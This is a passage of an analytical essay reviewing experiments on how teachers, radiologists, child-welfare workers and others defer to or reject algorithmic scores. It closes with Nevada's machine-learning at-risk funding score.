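Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effort explanation with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the firm's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. For some workers the first three were all right, and for others they were all wrong. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven, of which four were wrong.

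Half the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value. The extra work made the second group less likely to object. They let more wrong figures through, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics. Teachers might behave the same way if they could accept an AI grade with one click but had to write a justification to change it.

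A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, but attitudes to AI did seem to matter. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI, and those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also raised more false objections. Because researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, something else, such as carefulness, could explain both the scepticism and the better performance.

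How many errors the workers caught depended heavily on what they understood. They caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% when they needed to understand the rules about which emissions count. Every worker saw AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the other 69% were due to deference and how many the workers would have made on their own. A teacher who checks AI marks in a subject she doesn't know well may also let errors through because she lacks the knowledge to spot them, even if she is suspicious of the software.

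### People who reject or discount the advice

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the rejection of algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported it in 2015. In one of their tasks, people used admissions data to predict how well MBA students would do, which is close to what an early warning system does. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it outperformed human forecasters.

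Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when told it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and called this "algorithm appreciation". Both findings can be right, since people may start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it after seeing it fail. That doesn't always happen, though. In the emissions experiment, workers whose first three figures were all wrong treated the other seven much as everyone else did, perhaps because they had to spot the early errors themselves. If people turn against algorithms because they see them fail, teachers may turn against AI marking sooner than against dropout predictions, because a bad mark can be obvious within minutes, while a teacher may never learn whether a flagged pupil graduated.

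Researchers don't agree on which tasks produce automation bias and which produce aversion. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle find out the answer, while studies of aversion have mostly used forecasts. But most of the studies in the 2025 survey that found automation bias also involved forecasts. It is therefore unsafe to assume that teachers will defer to an AI mark and resist a dropout prediction, or the reverse.

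#### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

People can also follow advice and discount it in the same decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying it.

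When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. On average, however, they became no more accurate. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared their estimates with Bayes' rule, using a formula that lets people give each source of evidence the wrong weight:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

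Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight (b) than one's own information (d), and automation neglect as giving it less. Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives both sources full weight, so b and d are both 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, which is strong neglect. A weight of 0.26 would reduce a likelihood ratio of 7, like that of the flag at the hypothetical school, to about 1.7. A teacher who discounted the flag that heavily would raise their estimate of a student's risk from 10% to 16%, instead of the correct 44%.

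If the radiologists had only discounted the AI's predictions, they would have wasted some of its information. In some cases they did worse than that, because they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If both the prediction and the reading are based on the same faint shadow, the radiologist counts one piece of evidence twice. The AI improved radiologists' estimates when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, but worsened them when its prediction was in the middle of the range. When it gave a probability of 20% to 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them on average.

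A teacher who counts a student's absences twice, once on their own and once as part of the tool's flag, may also give too little weight to the other information behind the flag. Telling the teacher to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, wouldn't correct both mistakes.

#### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The laboratory studies don't show what happens when professionals make real decisions with a malfunctioning tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to study this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20, to help them decide which calls to investigate. If the risk was above a certain level, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made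 some of the scores wrong, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot.

The workers did take the tool into account. Cases that deserved the mandatory label had a 58% chance of being investigated before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, although the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But the workers sometimes overrode the tool. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

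The hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had picked out families who needed help. There was little sign that they corrected scores that were too high, except at the top of the range.

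The workers largely avoided errors of omission, but more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations would have happened anyway, because most of the mistaken scores were close to the true ones and the calls themselves may have been worrying. The fault was an accident, not an experiment, so nobody knows how the workers would have treated the same calls without a label.

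The workers also had advantages that many teachers lack. They heard the call, could open the records with the correct data, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. A new teacher who has always had a risk score for every pupil would be in a similar position.

### Telling the errors apart

Selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief, can look like automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Such a judge might follow the tool in most cases and appear deferential, although most of the harm would come from which scores the judge overrode. In Allegheny County, there was no sign that workers overrode the tool more readily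 for one race than for another.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown, whatever its source. If a teacher would have given an essay 68 unprompted, but gives it 60 after seeing an AI mark of 58, the cause may have nothing to do with computers, because a colleague's mark of 58 might have had the same effect. To establish that the AI's authority made the difference, a researcher would have to show some teachers the mark as a colleague's and others the same mark as an AI's.

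Each error therefore needs its own comparison:

| Error | What to compare | What would indicate the error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Cases the tool misses, with and without the tool | People miss more of them with the tool |
| Commission | The same cases with a wrong output and with none | People make more wrong decisions with the wrong output |
| Algorithm aversion | People's decisions and the advice they rejected | The advice would have done better |
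| Selective adherence | The same advice about students from different groups, with all else equal | People follow it more often when it fits a stereotype |
| Anchoring | The same work with a high number and a low number beside it | Judgements move towards the number shown |

Following a wrong output once doesn't prove automation bias, because the teacher might have made the same error unaided. Suppose 100 teachers mark an essay unaided and 30 misjudge it. Another 100 see a wrong AI mark first, and 50 misjudge it. If the wrong mark helped nobody, it accounts for 20 of those 50 errors, and the other 30 would have happened anyway. Nobody could tell from a single teacher's mark which kind of error she had made.

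Some of the 20 might not be biased either. A teacher who sees the AI's mark but not the essay has no contrary evidence to neglect. Another might reasonably skip most checks because the tool is rarely wrong and the marks count for little. Skitka's students had less excuse, because the correct information was on the same screen and they knew it was always right. However, they were also busy steering.

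Schools could run the comparison in the second row by temporarily hiding the tool's output from some staff. Few have a reason to do this once they have paid for the tool, so most of the evidence on how teachers handle wrong outputs comes from experiments with fictional pupils.

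## What teachers do when the score is wrong

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes one of the largest experiments with fictional pupils. In Greece, 1,339 schoolteachers saw an exercise in their own subject with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10, then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The researchers randomly varied both the work teachers saw and whether they were told that a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had marked it. The exercise had five parts, and a checklist beside it showed which were right, so teachers could find the deserved mark by counting the ticks. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient.

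The main measure was the gap between the teacher's mark and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3 points, and a teacher who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. The average gaps were:

| | Mark said to be a colleague's | Mark said to be an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (work worth 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| Too lenient (work worth 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 |

When a good pupil's mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an algorithm had given the mark. The raw difference was 0.200 points on a 10-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' county, subject and personal characteristics, it was 0.300 points (95% confidence interval 0.104 to 0.496). They report a 22% larger gap, which is the adjusted difference divided by 1.384. The raw difference would have given 14%.

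### The wrong number did more harm than its label

Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark, they left almost half of the three-point error in place, although they could see that four of the five answers were right. Assuming no teacher gave more than 8, the average final mark was about 6.6 when the original mark was labelled as a colleague's and 6.4 when it was labelled as AI's. The pupil would therefore have lost most of those points even without the AI label.

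Goulas and colleagues plausibly describe this as strong anchoring, but they can't say how strong it was because no group marked the exercise without first seeing a 5. Some teachers may have thought the one mistake serious enough to give a 7 even without seeing the 5. The label still made a difference when the researchers moved the deserved mark up or down by a point, but that check doesn't measure the anchoring.

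When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The adjusted estimate was −0.108, with an interval from −0.627 to 0.412, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a test across all the teachers found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

Teachers still left 1.813 points of error on the generous AI marks, more than they left on the harsh ones. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers "fully close the gap" when the AI mark is generous, but they closed only the difference between the two labels.

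Both errors matter because AI markers tend to make them together. The models in the OpRaise tests marked strong essays too low and weak essays too high, much as the Greek experiment gave a 5 both to work worth 8 and to work worth 2. When the teachers reviewed the supposed AI marks, they restored only about 2.6 of the 6 points that should separate those two pieces of work, again assuming that nobody overshot.

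The task was easier than real marking because it came with a checklist that gave away the answer, which few real assignments have. Without one, teachers might rely more on the suggested mark or read the work more carefully. The task was also less serious, since each teacher corrected only one mark and no pupil received it. The whole survey took a median of seven minutes. The teachers in the sample were older than Greek teachers overall, with an average age of 49 compared with 40. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a further trial that the same researchers registered in October 2025, tests whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

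### Why the label mattered is unclear

As a group, the Greek teachers were slower to correct a harsh mark when they thought it came from an algorithm, even though they didn't think highly of AI marking. At the end of the survey, they rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, and its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Most of their written reservations were about fairness to individuals. One teacher asked whether AI could take account of a pupil's absence through illness.

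These two findings are compatible, because a teacher may object to AI grading in principle and still assume that a particular mark is justified. The ratings are also averages, so the teachers who distrusted AI may not be the same ones who deferred to it. Even so, the findings show why a school can't rely on its staff's scepticism as a safeguard against wrong scores.

The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, overstates the results. The teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than a colleague, and the label changed their marking only when the mark was harsh.

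Goulas and colleagues also tried to explain the effect by asking teachers to rate the marker's ability, intentions, fairness, sense of responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. For ability, the calculation is:

indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (effect of perceived ability on the gap)

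For harsh marks, this was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The researchers conclude that teachers let the algorithm's harsh marks stand because they saw it as more capable than a colleague.

But they also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the algorithm, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. If that is right, the first number in the product is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second number is negative too. That would mean, contrary to the proposed explanation, that teachers who thought more highly of the marker corrected more of its error. The researchers note that the algorithm's disadvantage was smaller for harsh marks than for lenient ones, but this doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the analysis compares the algorithm with a colleague among harsh marks only.

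There are other reasons to doubt this account. The teachers rated the marker after choosing a mark, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done. The five ratings also overlap heavily. Ability supposedly explains 73% of the effect and responsibility 47%, which add up to more than 100%. The account works better for lenient marks, where teachers gave the algorithm lower ratings and lower ratings went with smaller gaps. For harsh marks, the experiment shows that the label changed what teachers did but does not show why.

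The differences between groups of teachers are also uncertain. The label had a statistically significant effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues describe deference as strongest among younger, highly educated and tech-confident teachers, though they advise caution. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups don't reliably differ, and some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. The results therefore don't give a head teacher good grounds for relying on older staff to check scores.

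### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The Greek experiment can't show how often teachers would have been wrong without advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared judgements made with and without advice, using 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's reply to a pupil who had solved a maths problem was effective praise. Effective praise credits the pupil's effort and mentions something specific, so "good job" isn't enough. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand.

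After a short training module, each participant judged five sets of 20 replies, one without help and four with labels from GPT-4. One of these four showed only the label, and the others added a written explanation, highlighting or both. In each labeled set, four labels were wrong, and three of those marked effective praise as ineffective. The researchers arranged for the first five labels to be right so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in the AI early.

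The table shows how often people were wrong without help and with the label alone:

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI label | Laypeople, no AI | Laypeople, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies the AI got wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| Replies the AI got right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| All replies | 30% | 30% | 29% | 26% |

The tutors got 66% of these replies wrong when shown the wrong label. Without any AI they got 52% wrong, which is about chance, because these were hard cases. Chen and colleagues call the whole 66% over-reliance, although the wrong label accounts for 14 percentage points of it.

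The label helped on the replies that the AI got right, but the tutors still answered 21% of them incorrectly. With only two possible answers, each of these errors meant rejecting correct advice. In an average set of 20 replies, the label prevented about 0.7 errors per tutor and caused about 0.6, so the tutors' overall accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 70.3%. The laypeople followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy rose from 71.4% to 74.2%. Both groups scored below the 80% they would have reached by copying every label.

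When tutors saw the AI's label, they made about 3.3 errors per set by rejecting correct advice and 2.6 by accepting wrong advice. Telling them to be more sceptical could therefore have increased their errors. Adding a written explanation raised their error rate to 75% when the AI was wrong and lowered it to 16% when the AI was right, so it seems to have made the label more persuasive in both cases.

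The tutors in Chen and colleagues' study were not very expert at this task, although the paper contrasts them as experts with laypeople as novices. The tutors' average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the laypeople. The two groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them, so experience may not explain why the tutors resisted the advice more. A six-second judgement about praise is also very different from marking an essay or placing a pupil in a class.

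### What else the teacher knows

Tutors and laypeople in that study had little information beyond a short reply. Teachers usually know more about their pupils, and two studies give some idea of how much that knowledge matters.

The German experiment described earlier is an extreme case, because the 372 instructors knew nothing about the pupils beyond the profiles. The platform's unexplained label accounted for 26% of the influence on their choices, but that share depends on the values used in the profiles. The pupils had taken 3, 9 or 17 exams. If the range had been 8 to 10, exams would probably have mattered less and the label's share would have risen.

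The instructors also had a reason to take the label seriously, because it could reflect information missing from the profiles. Mai and colleagues didn't explain the algorithm, but their instructions said the platform based its warnings on reading, deadlines, forum posts and written work, not all of which appeared in the profiles.

In a 2021 follow-up, Mai and colleagues gave 95 teachers much more information. The teachers graded four fictional pupils from a year's classwork, tests, participation and personal notes, then graded them again after seeing a report from the learning platform. The report covered activity and completed tests. It also gave a recommendation for two of the pupils, marking B as at risk and D as having a good prognosis.

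On a 16-step scale where 1 is best, and three steps make a full German grade, the average grades changed as follows:

| Pupil | Platform's recommendation | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10.86 | 10.17 |
| B | At risk | 8.78 | 9.12 |
| C | None | 5.35 | 5.64 |
| D | Good prognosis | 3.02 | 2.77 |

B's grade fell only slightly, by roughly a ninth of a full grade, and C's fell by almost as much without any warning. The largest change was an improvement by A, a quiet and often absent pupil whom the platform hadn't labelled. Mai and colleagues attribute this improvement to A's high activity on the platform, which a teacher wouldn't have seen in class.

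The warning may still have had some effect. Teachers who rated the recommendation more important tended to lower B's grade more, by 0.13 of a step for each point on a seven-point scale. But they gave these ratings after regrading, so some may have been explaining a change they had already made. The positive recommendation for D showed no such relationship.

This follow-up can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the activity data, because teachers received them together. It also had no group that graded twice without seeing a report, and there was no correct grade for any pupil, so a changed grade wasn't necessarily a mistake. The result suggests that a label influences teachers much less when they have already formed a judgement from other evidence, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

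#### When a person's report contradicts the score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested what happens when a score conflicts with a written report. Its three Dutch experiments were about teachers' jobs, not decisions about pupils. The task was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite her good record.

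Participants imagined sitting on a school board, as ordinary citizens can in the Netherlands, and having to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others that consultants had. All of them read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants couldn't follow both.

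Few of them followed the score. The table gives the share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest one:

| Experiment | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. In the first two experiments, the small differences in how often participants followed the algorithm and the consultants could be due to chance. In the third, participants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants.

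The timing of the third experiment probably matters, because the Dutch government had resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, using an algorithm that took nationality into account. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked about public bodies' use of algorithms. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. So the reluctance may have been a reaction to the scandal and not a settled attitude.

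Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias. Their experiments show that attributing the score to an algorithm gave it no extra authority, but it isn't clear that participants were right to override it. If they believed the score was 95% accurate, they had good reason to prefer it to a few lines from a personnel officer, and ignoring it might have been the mistake. The task also couldn't detect the kind of error seen in Greece. A teacher choosing a mark can drift a point or two towards a wrong number, but a slight influence wouldn't change most board members' choice of which person to dismiss.

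#### When the score fits a stereotype

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the Moroccan surname El Amrani instead of a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc analysed only participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3% of them dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

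The evidence for a difference is weak. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which is the standard justification for a one-sided test. But when they removed participants who had misread the task, the difference shrank and was no longer significant.

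With the Moroccan name, the low-scoring teacher's chance of dismissal rose less when the score came from an algorithm (from 10.6% to 11.6%) than when it came from consultants (from 6.2% to 12.9%). The difference between these increases could also be due to chance.

This may also not be selective adherence, because only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan name. Some participants may have been readier to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher, whatever her score. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to give the name to a teacher with a high score as well.

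The civil servants in the third experiment did the reverse, dismissing the low-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that they may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a government-linked survey.

There is even less evidence about pupils. In the first German experiment, names and pictures had only 8% of the influence, and pupils with Turkish names did slightly better than those with German names. But the researchers did not report whether instructors followed the platform's warning more readily for some names than for others, as selective adherence would require. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) have registered a trial to test whether pupils' names affect teachers' marks for identical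 work, and whether AI support changes this.

### Teachers who ignore or misread the dashboard

In all these experiments, participants were shown the output and had to respond to it, but a teacher at work can choose not to open the dashboard.

The Open University, a British distance-learning university, gave its tutors a dashboard that marked each student red, amber or green by how likely they were to hand in their next assignment. It also graphed their weekly clicks on the course website and listed their past scores. Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, studied its use on ten science and technology courses in 2017–18 and interviewed 30 tutors.

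Tutors used the dashboard less as the courses went on. Counting each tutor at most once a week, Olney and colleagues recorded 765 visits in the first 11 weeks, 384 in the next 12 and 205 after that. They describe this as a halving roughly every 11 weeks. But two of the ten courses had ended before the last period, and on the other eight, visits halved and then fell by about another third. Part of the decline was deliberate, because tutors wanted to get to know their students early.

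Twenty-five of the 30 tutors criticised the predictions, which they called "a bit too crude" and "completely wrong". They found the plain records of clicks and assignments more useful. Many went back to their own lists and spreadsheets, and 11 said the dashboard had contributed nothing to how they supported students.

We can't tell from the interviews whether the tutors were right about the predictions, because nobody checked their complaints against the outcomes. A warning can be useful even if most flagged students turn out fine, as in the hypothetical school where 56% of the flags were false alarms. A tutor who phones a student with a red light and then receives the assignment may count the red light as an error, even if the call prompted the student to submit. But the tutors had information the system lacked, such as an email explaining why a student had gone quiet.

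Twenty-one tutors used the dashboard at least once to confirm what they already believed. One described opening it "to confirm a hunch". This protects students from some wrong predictions, because the tutor has other evidence before she looks. But a dashboard used this way can't alert her to a struggling student she hasn't thought about. Seven tutors said that a prediction had prompted them to act, or would if they had no other information. Only one could describe a case in which a warning had revealed a problem the tutor didn't know about and, in the tutor's view, kept the student on the course.

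These tutors had volunteered for the interviews and may have been keener on the dashboard than their colleagues. Across the university, 90% of tutors with access looked at the predictions in 2015–16, when only 58 had access. In 2018–19, when almost 3,500 had access, 33% did. In earlier interviews cited by Olney and colleagues, tutors called the dashboard useful and easy to use, but they seldom used it. The Greek teachers showed the opposite mismatch between what they said and what they did.

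Other research at the Open University found that students did better when their tutors used the dashboard more, so low use isn't necessarily good for students. This could be because the warnings helped, or because conscientious tutors both check dashboards and teach well.

Teachers who use a dashboard may not understand it. *Investigating the Effect of Visualization Literacy and Guidance on Teachers' Dashboard Interpretation* (2024) reports an experiment in which teachers thought aloud while using dashboards about students' group work on Zoom and Google Docs. Teachers who were less skilled at reading charts gave shallower interpretations. Added guidance, such as colours and notes that pointed out trends, didn't deepen anyone's interpretation. Some guidance helped teachers complete tasks correctly, but too much could hinder them.

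However, teachers with weaker chart skills were not significantly less likely to complete the tasks correctly. A teacher might correctly pick out the group that wrote least without asking whether its members had planned their work on paper. She has failed to consider what the output leaves out, whereas a teacher who defers to the output has weighed it against other evidence and decided to trust it.

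### When teachers defer

People deferred most clearly when the output was a number on the same scale as the judgement they had to make. The Greek teachers treated the 5 as a starting point rather than settled fact, and on average they moved about halfway from it towards the right mark. That still left a good pupil's mark more than one point out of 10 too low. Harsh marks had a larger effect when they were labelled as coming from an AI, but most of the effect remained when the wrong mark came from a colleague.

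People also gave an output more weight when they had little other information. This would explain the large influence of the platform's label in the first German experiment, and perhaps why a wrong AI label misled people about praise they found hard to judge. The influence was much smaller on the German teachers who had already graded the pupils from a year's notes. It was smaller still in the Dutch experiments, where a written evaluation contradicted the output. At the Open University, tutors mostly trusted their own knowledge of the students.

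No study varied these conditions one at a time, so this pattern is a reasonable guess, not an established rule. If it is right, a teacher is most likely to accept an error when she sees a suggested mark before reading the work, or a warning about a pupil she has never met. When she knows the pupil well, she is more likely to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning.

The experiments also left out the pressures of a job. Nobody had to justify overriding a score to a principal or a parent, and the Open University's tutors didn't have to use the dashboard. Sarah Wysocki's employer dismissed her because of her score despite her good record, a choice that more than three-quarters of the Dutch participants declined to make.

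## How institutions come to rely on scores they cannot check

Wysocki taught in Washington, D.C., where the district used a formula that combined several ratings of each teacher. For teachers like her, a score calculated from pupils' test results made up half the total. Her supervisors' praise also counted, but not enough to outweigh a low score. Under this formula, she could lose her job even if nobody who knew her work believed the score.

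An organisation can therefore treat a score as fact even if none of its staff defer to it as some teachers did in the experiments. This may happen because the people who adopt a score benefit from it in ways that don't depend on its accuracy.

### Numbers as a defence

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Members of a secure profession can simply say that they used their judgement, but an official whom critics might accuse of favouritism needs to show that anyone following the same rule would have made the same decision.

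One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the expected benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and at first the Corps had wide freedom to estimate both. Then railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its figures, and the Corps responded with increasingly detailed and uniform rules. French state engineers also calculated a great deal, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more freedom to decide what their calculations meant. He argues that the strictest rules came from outside pressure, not from the engineers' confidence in their figures.

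A principal with 60 tutoring places and 100 plausible candidates is in a similar position to the Corps. If she chooses by judgement, the parents of the other 40 can ask why she passed over their child. If she takes the 60 pupils with the highest risk scores, she has an answer that doesn't depend on whether the scores are any good. She may do this in good faith, since her judgement might favour the parents who complain loudest, and a mediocre rule applied to everyone could be fairer. But the rule protects her only if she makes no exceptions, so she has a reason to apply it even when she knows it is wrong about a particular child.

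Porter's evidence comes mostly from engineers, accountants and actuaries. It explains why a school system might behave like this, but doesn't show that any has done so.

### Three routes to reliance

The most direct way to make staff act on a score they doubt is to write it into a rule about money or grade promotion. Florida, for example, requires schools to hold back third-graders who score at the lowest level on the state reading test, unless they qualify for an exemption. A teacher who thinks a child's score is wrong can't simply promote the child, because someone first has to make the case for an exemption.

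When an institution buys a proprietary model, whose workings the company keeps secret, staff can say that a score looks wrong. But they can't show where the calculation went wrong, so their objections are easy to dismiss.

Staff may also have to show that their decisions rest on data. According to the Commission on School Funding's *Minutes Summary* (2026), a 2025 Nevada law requires each district and charter school to report every year how it uses state funding to improve pupils' performance, with supporting data. A principal who spends the money on pupils with worrying scores can cite those scores in the report, while one who relies on her own concerns about pupils has less to include, even if she is right. Members of the commission, which advises the state on its funding formula, also discussed how hard it is to trace particular money to particular results. Such a report can therefore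 show that a school used data without showing that its pupils benefited.

### Nevada's at-risk score

All three routes are present in Nevada, the first state to distribute school funding by a machine-learning score. The state used to count pupils as at risk if they were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, the usual American proxy for low family income. That measure was becoming less informative because a school where more than 25% of pupils qualify can now offer free meals to everyone. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that state officials expected the number of eligible pupils to reach 380,000, or 78% of the total.

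The state replaced it with the "grad score", which comes from an early warning system made by Infinite Campus. The company's software already held the records of every Nevada district. The model compares each pupil with earlier pupils on about 70 to 75 inputs, including grades, absences, behaviour, household size and how often parents log in to the school's website. It gives each pupil a score from 50 to 150, where a lower score means a lower estimated chance of graduating on time.

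Each October, the state sets a cutoff score that identifies the lowest-scoring fifth of pupils. The cutoff was 72 in the first year. Schools get extra money for pupils at or below it, unless they already get money for those pupils as English learners or pupils with disabilities.

The number of pupils who qualified fell from 288,000 in 2022–23 to 63,000 the following year. (Other reports put the earlier figure at more than 270,000 or more than 240,000.) At Mater Academy, a group of charter schools in Las Vegas with many poor pupils, the number fell from about 1,700 to 45.

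The payment for each pupil rose at the same time, from $303 to about $2,900, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a reprint from The New York Times. A school therefore received more money in total if it kept more than about a tenth of the pupils it had previously been paid for. Carson City's schools kept enough to gain money, and the district created a new post at each school to help struggling pupils. Mater kept less than 3% and considered cutting its after-school tutoring.

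Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group that opposes the new rule, told the commission that a school with some 2,000 pupils, only 45 of whom qualified, had to cut its budget by several million dollars. Losing the old payment can't explain a cut that large, because $303 for each of 2,000 pupils is about $600,000. The school may have been counting older programmes that had ended, or money it had expected to receive.

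### What the model decided and what lawmakers decided

Nevada's AI system ranks pupils, and a ranking can't show how many of them need help. Lawmakers settled the number counted as at-risk in 2023, when the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Revised Statutes* defined an at-risk pupil as one "within the quintile of pupils determined to be most in need" of help to graduate. A fifth of Nevada's 485,000 pupils is 97,000, and about 63,000 remained after the state removed English learners and pupils with disabilities. Choosing a fifth of the pupils at random would have produced a similar total. The New York Times article nonetheless describes the system as having calculated that the state's earlier count was far too high.

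Some of the complaints about the score are therefore complaints about the law:

| Feature of the rule | Who decided it | Would a more accurate model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 63,000 pupils qualify | Lawmakers, by choosing the lowest fifth | No |
| "At risk" means at risk of not graduating | Lawmakers and the State Board of Education | No |
| A pupil at the cut-off brings in the full payment and a pupil just above it brings in nothing | Lawmakers and state officials | No |
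| Which pupils are in the lowest fifth | Infinite Campus's model | Yes |

Educate Nevada Now describes a homeless pupil who had spent a year moving from couch to couch but didn't qualify for at-risk funding because they were on track to graduate. They were on track only because school administrators were driving them to class. The model may have been right that the pupil would graduate, but its prediction depended on that help continuing, and the school got no at-risk funding to pay for it.

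Officials and critics disagree about why the cutoff is at the 20th percentile. Educate Nevada Now accuses the state of choosing how many pupils to fund and then setting the cutoff to match. It says Infinite Campus told customers in a promotional video that the score could be "adjusted to meet the bandwidth". The company's founder, Charlie Kratsch, told Lieberman that it doesn't advise states on where to set the cutoff. But its software labels pupils below the 5th percentile high risk and those between the 5th and 20th medium risk, and Nevada kept those boundaries.

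State officials were pleased that the new count was close to the 19% or so of pupils who fail to graduate on time, but this match is weaker support for the count than it seems. The lowest fifth would contain all the future non-graduates only if the model ranked pupils almost perfectly, so a less accurate model has to flag more pupils to include them all. The 19% is also the failure rate after schools have helped many pupils graduate. Mark Mathers, the finance chief of Washoe County's schools, objected that if 20% are at risk and 20% don't graduate, "then we've done nothing to help those kids".

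### How good the ranking is

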